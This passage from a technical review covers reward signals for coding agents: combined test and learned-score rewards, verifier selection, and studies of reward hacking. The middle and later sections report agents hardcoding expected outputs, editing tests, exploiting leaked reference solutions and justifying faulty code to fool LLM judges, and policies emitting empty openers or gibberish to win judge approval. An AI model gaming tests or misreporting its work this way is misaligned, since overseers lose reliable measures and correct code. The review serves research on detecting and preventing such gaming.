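- r = 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- r = s if the agent finishes but the patch fails
- r = −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at one issue and finishes all of them. The training algorithm is a relative of GRPO and, like GRPO, computes advantages from the group's mean and standard deviation.

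| Attempt | Tests | Score s | Combined reward | Advantage, tests alone | Advantage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.00 | +1.35 |
| B | Pass | 0.3 | 1.3 | +1.00 | +0.48 |
| C | Fail | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.00 | −0.55 |
| D | Fail | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.28 |

Tests alone cannot separate A from B. The combined reward reinforces A almost three times as strongly, and it discourages C less than D.

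If A and B were the only attempts, tests alone would give both an advantage of zero, while the combined reward would give A +1 and B −1. Scores of 0.52 and 0.50 would produce the same +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The scorer therefore has the most influence when the attempts have the same test results, even if its scores for them differ only slightly.

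Since s lies between 0 and 1, a patch that passes never gets a lower reward than one that fails. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends this kind of safeguard and warns against weighted sums in which a high score can offset failed tests. Even with the safeguard, when most patches in a group pass, a correct patch with a low score can get a reward below the group's mean. Its advantage is then negative, and training makes the patch less likely.

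### Four rewards, one agent

The agent was another Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which made 16 attempts at each training task. After training, Shum and colleagues gave it one attempt at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 54.8% with the combined reward and 51.8% with tests alone. With the learned score alone, it improved faster at first but converged less well, which Shum and colleagues attributed to errors in the score. With tests alone, it improved slowly and levelled off early. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

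| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and learned score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Learned score alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Badly calibrated score alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The gain of 3 points on SWE-bench Verified means 15 more issues solved, and each of the two figures has a sampling error of about 2 points. The combination also came first on the other four benchmarks, so a lucky set of issues is an unlikely explanation. A lucky training run is still possible, since all five results come from the same trained agents.

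Training on the learned score alone worked about as well as training on tests alone on these four benchmarks. Training on the badly calibrated score worked far worse, with the agent reaching 15.0% on Terminal Bench against 30.0% for tests alone. That score came from a scorer of the same general kind, trained on only 5,000 examples.

### Equally good at picking, very different as rewards

Shum and colleagues found that a scorer can be good at picking the best of many attempts and still be a poor reward for training. Developers often choose a scorer by counting how many of its picks are correct, so this test can mislead them. Picks by two early scorers, A and B, raised the share of solved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training with A as the reward produced steady improvement, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

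Picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score. If a scorer rates two correct attempts in a group 0.95 and 0.2, and several wrong ones 0.6, it picks a correct attempt. Training on these scores, however, would discourage the second correct attempt and favour the wrong ones over it. The AUC falls as such reversals become more common. It was 0.095 lower for B than for A, which means roughly 10 more reversals in every 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt.

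A was also three times better calibrated, but the evidence that calibration matters in itself is weaker. Shum and colleagues derive that poor calibration biases the training updates, assuming the score is used directly as the reward. Their actual algorithm, like GRPO, is unaffected by an error that raises the scores of all attempts in a group equally. Calibration errors matter when they distort the gaps between attempts at the same task, or when they change the weight of the score relative to the reward of 1 for passing the tests.

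The experiment cannot separate the two properties, because the scorers differed in several ways. Both learned from 20,000 examples, but A's came from several agents and task collections, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from one agent and one collection, with four failures for every success. The result does show that a scorer can be good at picking and still be unsuitable as a reward.

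### Choosing a patch with tests and a score

Some months before *SWE-RM*, *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combined the two kinds of evaluator to select patches, but did not use them for training. Its agent solved 34.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. With 26 attempts per issue, a perfect selector would have solved 64.4%, the share of issues with at least one correct attempt.

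The test-based selector used a second model to write new tests for each issue. It discarded patches that broke more of the project's existing tests than the others did, then ranked the rest by how many new tests they passed. The test-free selector was a 14-billion-parameter model trained to answer YES or NO, much like the scorer in *SWE-RM*. The test-based selector reached 43.7%, the test-free selector reached 42.8%, and the two together reached 51.0%.

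The combination helped because the two selectors had different weaknesses. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Many either did not reproduce the bug or failed even on the reference solution. For a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

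The scorer relied heavily on the record of the agent's work, including its commentary. When Jain and colleagues trained a version on the patch alone, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, even though the patch determines whether the code works. In one wrong attempt that the scorer accepted, its attention was concentrated on passages where the agent announced that it had fixed the bug. Relying on such announcements does little harm as long as the agent stays the same, but if the agent were trained on the score, a confident announcement would be an obvious shortcut to learn.

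Jain and colleagues first kept only the patches with the highest scores, then added each patch's score to the number of new tests it passed. The number of tests is a whole number and the score lies between 0 and 1, so the score mainly breaks ties. A patch that passes seven tests and has a score of 0.9 totals 7.9, which beats a patch that passes seven with a score of 0.4 but loses to any patch that passes eight. The result was 49.8% without the initial filtering by score and 47.4% without the new tests.

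Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, used off-the-shelf models instead of a trained scorer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist, usually of about 20 items, each with a weight from 1 to 3. The items cover the scope of the change, the requirements in the bug report, expected behaviour when the code runs, and forbidden moves such as weakening existing tests. GPT-5 then marks each item as met or not met, and the score is the weighted share of items met. Raghavendra and colleagues gave GPT-5 the patch but withheld the agent's commentary because of the finding in *R2E-Gym*.

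They compared selectors on 16 attempts per issue by each of two agents. The table gives the percentage of issues solved.

| Selector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 scoring the patch directly | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Checklist | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Checklists that Claude wrote from the bug report, without looking at the repository, did worse by 4.0 points for the first agent and 1.4 for the second. Adding the scores from the written tests to the checklist worked better than either alone.

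The checklist scores agreed well with the benchmark's hidden tests, with an AUC of 0.886. One disagreement involved a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when a user saved a figure containing a small inset plot. The agent's patch prevented the crash by giving the inset a dummy box of zero size, but the layout then ignored the inset. The patch passed the hidden tests but lost marks on the checklist, which required the inset to keep its position and size.

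Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist, using a sample of 100 issues. GPT-5 classified 54% of the checklist's objections as useful and 46% as unhelpful, for example because they demanded one particular way of fixing the bug. GPT-5 had also scored the patches, so this is not an independent check. Raghavendra and colleagues did not try the checklist as a training reward, and they name reward hacking as a challenge in doing so. Training on it would reward an agent for meeting the unhelpful demands as well as the useful ones.

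### When a score adds something to tests

A score adds information about correctness only where the test results leave doubt. Model-written tests leave a lot of doubt, which explains why combining them with a score gained more than 7 points in *R2E-Gym*. Even if the tests were perfect, a score could still help training by showing which failed attempts came close.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, tested whether training benefits more from ranking an agent's passing attempts or its failing ones. After each round, the agent compares pairs of its own attempts at the same task that had the same test result, using the reference solution as a guide. The comparisons become bonuses and penalties too small to lift a failure above a pass. On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent solved 31.0% of issues after training with tests alone. Ranking only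 the passing attempts raised this to 32.0%, and ranking only the failures raised it to 33.2%. Ranking both gave 33.1%, and random bonuses gave 30.9%.

Repeated evaluations of the same agent varied by about a point, so the gain from ranking passes could be noise. This weakens the argument that tests are sparse because they don't separate good passes from poor ones. Separating near misses from hopeless attempts seems to matter more. But the benchmark also scores agents with tests, which give no extra credit for a neater fix, so a benefit like the one in the Matplotlib example would not appear in these percentages.

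A good enough score can also nearly replace tests. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a verifier that searches the repository for evidence and compares a patch with the reference solution without running either. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 62.0% with this verifier and to 62.4% with tests, but left it at 60.6% with a weaker trained scorer. The verifier had an AUC of 81.0%, compared with 66.7% for the weaker scorer. GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 75.9% without special training, so a strong off-the-shelf judge can be more accurate than a weak trained one, although the paper did not use GPT-5.4 as a reward.

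On programming-contest problems, training with a learned score has outperformed training with tests. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer on solutions labelled by reliable tests, then used it to train two Qwen3 models. Averaged over four benchmarks, the smaller model solved 38.6% of problems, compared with 37.0% after training with tests, and the larger one solved 43.4%, compared with 39.1%. Two existing reward models did worse than tests at both sizes, and one made training collapse in a longer run. The successful scorer still depended on execution, because it had learned from test results on the same set of problems. *CodeScaler* also gave zero reward to any program with invalid syntax, since a scorer might otherwise give high scores to plausible code that could not run.

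## When coding agents satisfy the tests without doing the task

Passing the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which supplied many of the scores in the training experiments above, is only a proxy for fixing the bug. Like the tests for `median`, these tests can pass wrong code or fail correct code. An agent that can access the tests or the expected answers may also pass without solving the problem.

### Tests that cover too little

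A project's developers may reject a patch even if it passes every test. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. Most of these patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that their projects had accepted years earlier and approved only 68% of them, so such decisions vary a good deal. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the model-written patches that pass the tests.

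Some rejections concerned style, which tests don't measure. Others were for patches that broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, which better tests would have caught. The agents had only one attempt and could not respond to a review, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't do better. But an optimiser that follows only the tests gets no signal to correct any of these faults.

### Tests that reject correct work

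OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that it did not mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails. Another set covers three bugs, although the description mentions only one.

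OpenAI's audit targeted problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. The 82 flawed problems it found are 16% of the 500, but it did not audit the rest of the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. However, a maintainer's approval is a stricter standard than working code.

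In training, such tests penalise correct answers, and they can also reward memorisation rather than coding ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework in question. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so all had seen part of the benchmark in training.

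OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

### Agents that game the tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) made it easy for agents to game the tests and counted how often they did. They took 154 hard programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder that held the problem, a file for the solution, a script that runs the tests, and most of the test cases with their expected answers. The agent could read, edit and run all these files. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

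Hardcoding answers to known test cases and changing the tests or the script both counted as reward hacking. Heuristic solutions were a separate category. These follow a rule that works for many of the test inputs but not in general, such as returning 0 for every large input. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which either accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the description. The table gives the percentage of submissions in each category.

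| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 145 problems with sound tests | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Heuristic solution, same problems | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Reward hacking, 9 problems with faulty tests | 44.4 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| Heuristic solution, same problems | 11.1 | 22.2 | 0 |

Reward hacking was rare when the tests were sound, at one to three submissions per agent. It was far more common on the nine problems with faulty tests, though nine is a very small sample. Tests that reject correct work may therefore also encourage reward hacking, since hardcoding the expected answer can be almost the only way to pass them.

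Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 2026, with the same set of tools and found no significant overall trend in gaming over time. Anthropic's reasoning models gamed less with each generation, but newer models also solved more of the problems, so they may just have had less need to game this benchmark.

To detect gaming, the study used the hidden test cases, a check for changes to the test files, and LLM judges that read the solution. People then reviewed every submission that any of these flagged. The hidden tests detected gaming poorly. Fourteen submissions passed all visible tests but failed a hidden one, and four of these were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also failed to flag three of Claude's heuristic solutions.

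The judges did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every known case of gaming and wrongly flagged one legitimate solution, which contained an adjustable parameter. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. But the judges had only 12 confirmed cases to find, and people only spot-checked the unflagged submissions. Contest solutions are also short, which makes gaming easier to see than in a large project.

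### When every pass is a violation

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the description and to stop if the tests were flawed. Any pass shows that the agent violated the description, so no separate detector is needed. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer, but only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test inputs.

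Gabor and colleagues object that some of these agents corrected a test that was plainly wrong. Doing so broke an explicit instruction, but a developer might have welcomed the correction. The rates are therefore a better measure of how often agents break instructions to pass tests than of how often they would cheat on a fair task.

How often agents cheated depended heavily on the set-up. When LiveCodeBench tests contradicted each other, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with strict ones that told it to stop and explain the flaw. On similar SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%, but adding an option to hand the task to a human reduced it to 9%. That option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only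 preserved that performance and stopped agents from changing them, but agents could still write code for particular test cases.

Every pass was a known violation, so Zhong and colleagues could also measure how well LLM judges detect gaming. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86 to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, where solutions span several files, Sonnet caught 42 to 50% and Opus 57 to 65%. In one case that Opus missed, the task was to replace outdated option names in Django, but the altered test required an outdated name. The agent's code kept giving that name priority, and the agent explained that this preserved backward compatibility. Opus accepted the explanation, although the code did the opposite of what the task required.

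### Shortcuts in the data

An agent can also game a measurement without changing the code that performs it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) had agents build statistical models and improve their scores on a public test set. In one task, the training and test data came from the same entities, such as users or devices, so an agent could look up an entity's typical value instead of predicting it. In another, the training data contained near-copies of test examples. A third task had random labels, so only overfitting to the public test set could produce a consistent gain. A hidden test set without these shortcuts measured real performance.

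Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, classified an average of 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The definition was broad enough to include ordinary optimisation that happened to fit the public test set. But in 59% of the runs that both judges flagged, the agent had in writing either identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid.

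The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but this overstates their reliability as detectors because Prasad and colleagues gave them the hidden test scores, which an ordinary monitor would not have. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, each judge matched 19 of 25 human labels. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases and matched the human label in 18. In the other five they made the same mistake, so agreement between judges does not prove they are right. Typical runs are easier than these cases, so these figures do not estimate the judges' accuracy on typical runs.

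*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids the need for such judgements by planting decoys in 89 coding environments. Each environment automatically detects when an agent exploits a decoy.

### Newer models and leaked solutions

The largest recent audit, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), used LLM judges to examine 3,810 successful attempts at ordinary benchmarks without planted traps. It counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the evaluation or misrepresented its work in a way that could affect the grade. The table shows the results for SWE-bench Pro.

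| Model | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Unintended access to the reference solution was a major cause, especially through the project's recorded history, which can contain the human fix. Rates were much lower on Terminal-Bench, another set of coding tasks, where the highest reported rate was 13%, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

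The drop in violation rates among the newest models is encouraging but hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues did not equalise access to project histories or the internet, so part of the drop may come from the environment. A model that stops cheating may also fail tasks it used to pass, which removes those tasks from the calculation. But this explains little of Anthropic's improvement, because Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that both it and Fable 5.1 passed.

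Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured how much such access can inflate a score. Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from 91% to 82% in a stricter environment.

### Tests that agents write

Agents can also write the checks themselves, for example when they create their own training tasks. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write a program for each of 222 tasks that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. It then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including correct but unusual ones and deliberate attempts to fool the check. The main score is equivalent to Youden's J multiplied by 100. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1, and the weakest model scored 10.6.

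The programs rejected 79 to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70% of valid ones. In the records of nine models, at least 88% of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the rules allowed, so its program rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent's trial did not reveal the mistake, because its sample solution left out the same query and the trial never finished.

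In GRPO, a check that rejects everything wastes computation but does not teach a shortcut. A check that accepts a deliberate attempt to fool it is more dangerous. The 19 models' programs accepted such attempts in 0.8 to 13.6% of cases.

### Preventing and repairing flaws

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists precautions for users of AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. It names three risks:

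- **One part of the score dominates.** If the total is a weighted sum, the search may raise one component and ignore the rest. Users should reduce that component's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to calibrate.
- **Breaking a rule pays.** If the penalty is too small, a program can score higher by violating a constraint. Users should increase the penalty substantially and, if necessary, state that violations make a solution invalid.
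- **The evaluator itself has a weakness.** Rounding errors or leaked test data may produce artificially high scores. Users should fix the random seeds and test the winning programs on held-out data.

Google Cloud also recommends blocking functions that could give a program access to its surroundings, confirming that the search changed only the permitted code, and running each program twice to check that the outputs match. An evaluation that finishes suspiciously fast may mean the program contains the answer. The scoring code should be in a file the model cannot read.

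These precautions have drawbacks. Hiding the scoring code makes it harder to exploit, but can also deprive optimisers of the detail that helped them in earlier experiments. Testing the winners on held-out data can reveal a false success, but only after the search has used its budget on it.

Most of these measures depend on people being able to inspect a test's code, whereas a judge's error may depend on how an answer is phrased. This suggests that flaws in tests are easier to repair, and the evidence largely supports this for bugs and leaks. While preparing VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues discarded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes. Epoch AI prevents agents from looking up human fixes by deleting the later project history and blocking internet access. Luo and colleagues cite a system in which one agent attacks the tests,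 another repairs them and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics processors, the system reduced the success rate of attacks from 62% to 0%.

In three case studies, Luo and colleagues found that blocking the recorded exploit was not enough, because the same information could remain available by another route. They therefore ran new agents on the repaired tasks and audited every new pass. After the final repairs, no agent reached the protected information.

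Missing tests and excessive demands are much harder to find. Three experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet OpenAI's audit found dozens with serious flaws. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers identified low test coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of tasks, while AI agents did so in 4.1%. Luo and colleagues relied on LLM judges to find suspicious passes, so their method can miss flaws in the tests that the judges fail to recognise. However, the judges matched the human verdict in all 31 sampled cases where two human reviewers agreed.

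A judge's flaws can be listed too, and JudgeBiasBench measured twelve of them. The clearer advantage of tests is that repairs to them are easier to verify. Developers can replay a recorded exploit against the corrected test and normally get the same result each time, whatever explanation the agent gives. A judge told to reject appeals to backward compatibility might still accept the same faulty code if the agent offers a different excuse.

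## Which of a judge's flaws a trained model finds first

Many judges that are given the correct answer as a reference still accept answers with no content, though theirs should be the easiest judging task. A reference-based judge only has to decide whether the policy's answer means the same as the reference. Developers use such judges where a simple rule would reject correct answers written in another form, such as "90 minutes" instead of "1.5 hours".

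### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, its whole answer was "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases, and most of the rest were similar openers, such as an introduction to a step-by-step solution. The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

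To see how common the flaw was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten such strings as answers to the questions in five benchmarks. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the other six were openers, including the word "Solution" in four languages. None is a real answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the false-positive rates in per cent.

| Judge | Average | Highest for any string and benchmark |
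|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, with truncated answers in its training data | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 67 to 91% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4's highest rate was for a blank space, which it accepted as the answer to more than half of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

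Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty answers than those with 7 and 14 billion, which graded accurately with few false positives. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

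Asking the judge to reason before answering, and taking the majority of five verdicts, did not reliably lower the rate. It reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-72B on general-knowledge questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school arithmetic from 12.8% to 87.6%.

The more dependable repair was to train the judge on examples of empty answers. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, labelled it wrong, and added it to the set. These sentences typically describe the calculation to come without doing it. Ordinary training as a judge had already removed most of the false positives, and adding the truncated answers removed most of the rest (last three rows of the table). The ten test strings were not in the training data, so the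 judge had learned more than a list of those strings.

The repaired judge did not become too strict. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.90. The judge trained without truncated answers scored 0.91, and the untrained model scored 0.80. However, Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on fixed inputs, not against a policy in training.

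### Two flawed judges, one exploited

A judge can have such a flaw without the policy finding it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics. A rule compared each answer with the reference, and an LLM judge reconsidered the answers the rule rejected. The judge was a small DeepSeek model in one run and the same model fine-tuned for this task in another. Fine-tuning had raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct.

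After about 450 training steps, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge began to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. Its reward jumped, while GPT-4o, the reference grader, rated fewer and fewer of its answers correct. Nothing similar happened with the original judge. The best version of the policy trained with the original judge averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge.

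Testing the judges on their own would not have predicted this difference. When Huang and colleagues submitted answers made of empty symbols, the fine-tuned judge accepted 30% and the original accepted 24%. They suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a more precise explanation. GRPO can reinforce a shortcut only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore measure both rates before training and multiply them:

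exposure = (share of the policy's answers that use the shortcut) × (judge's false-positive rate for it)

Multiplying this by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewards for the shortcut per step. Suppose a step has 256 answers and the policy sometimes uses one of two shortcuts. In the first, it writes that its algorithms are advanced and its answer is correct, but gives no answer. In the second, it writes that the answer is correct and that a proof will follow, but gives no proof.

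| Shortcut | Produced | Accepted | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | 2% of answers | 61% of the time | 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 |
| Promised proof | 0.5% of answers | 90% of the time | 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2 |

Someone who examined only the judge would worry more about the promised proof. Exposure predicts that the policy will exploit the boast first.

Testing this required a policy that uses such shortcuts often enough, and the chosen model, a Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly ever did. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers matched any of the patterns in the study. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns:

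1. They took 13 patterns from Huang and colleagues and added the openers studied by Zhao and colleagues. Each judge graded one typical string per pattern as the answer to 471 problems, which gave its false-positive rate for that string.
2. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct answers, with the strings replacing some of them. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Across three versions of the policy, every pattern appeared once at each of these rates, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it.
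3. They sampled thousands of answers from each version to measure how often it now produced each pattern, and recorded the exposures.
4. They trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, each with eight answers to 32 questions. The judge's verdict was the only reward.
5. Every ten steps, a hidden gold check compared a sample of the policy's answers with the references by rule. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of answers that used it, were wrong and still won the judge's approval had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

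Four judges accounted for 24 of the 36 main runs, half on hard questions and half on easy ones. Nine more runs used three other judges to test whether the results carried over, and the remaining three were controls with no planted patterns. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest frequency in two. In five, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

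Exposure also helped predict whether the policy would exploit any pattern during a run. On hard questions, the policy did so in 12 of the 13 runs where the highest exposure was at least 1.92 rewards per step, and in none of the eight where it was lower.

Across all combinations of run and pattern for the four main judges, exposure separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for frequency. Exposure and the false-positive rate have similar AUCs because the judges almost never accepted many of the patterns, and either measure can be used to rule those out. The two measures differ mainly in which of the remaining patterns they rank first. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a worse predictor than chance, with an AUC of 0.379.

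The planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than one would expect by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs, while the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in four and frequency alone in two. One pair was the boast and the promised proof, with rates close to those in the table above. The boast won both runs, at steps 50 and 60, which was earlier than the predicted steps 81 and 82 but within the predictions' margin.

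Exposure also explains the contrast Huang and colleagues observed. Their fine-tuned judge accepted the string "{" on 63% of the problems, compared with 13% for the original. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges on hard questions, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers.

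An independent experiment that Gupta and Joshi review supports the same conclusion. It used an arithmetic checker with artificial flaws. The damage depended on how often the policy initially produced the trigger for a flaw, multiplied by the advantage the trigger earned. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Blocking a single pattern gave little protection. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern the policy had exploited before. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

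### Why another shortcut can take over

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it predicts the first shortcut but not necessarily the last. In one of the two runs with the boast and the promised proof, the policy began exploiting the boast at step 50 and the promised proof at step 70. By step 300, the promised proof had replaced the boast.

This happens because GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. At the start of these runs, the judge accepted about 21% of all answers. It accepted both shortcuts much more often than that, so the more frequent one was rewarded more often. But once boasts fill most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches the boasts' own rate of 61%, and one more boast gains nothing on average. A promised proof, accepted 90% of the time, still beats the average and becomes more likely.

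This can happen only if the policy still produces the better shortcut. In the other run with the same pair, the policy had stopped promising proofs before training could reinforce the habit, and the boast remained dominant. Across all the experiments, six runs had a second exploited pattern, and in all six the judge accepted it more readily than the first. A flaw with a very high false-positive rate is therefore worth repairing even if its exposure is low.

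### Why only hard questions led to exploitation

The policy exploited the judge only on hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy questions, which the original policy had solved five to seven times in eight, the policy exploited nothing, even when a pattern's exposure reached 9.4 rewards per step.

One reason is that rarer successes earn a larger advantage, as in the earlier GRPO example. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets

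A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

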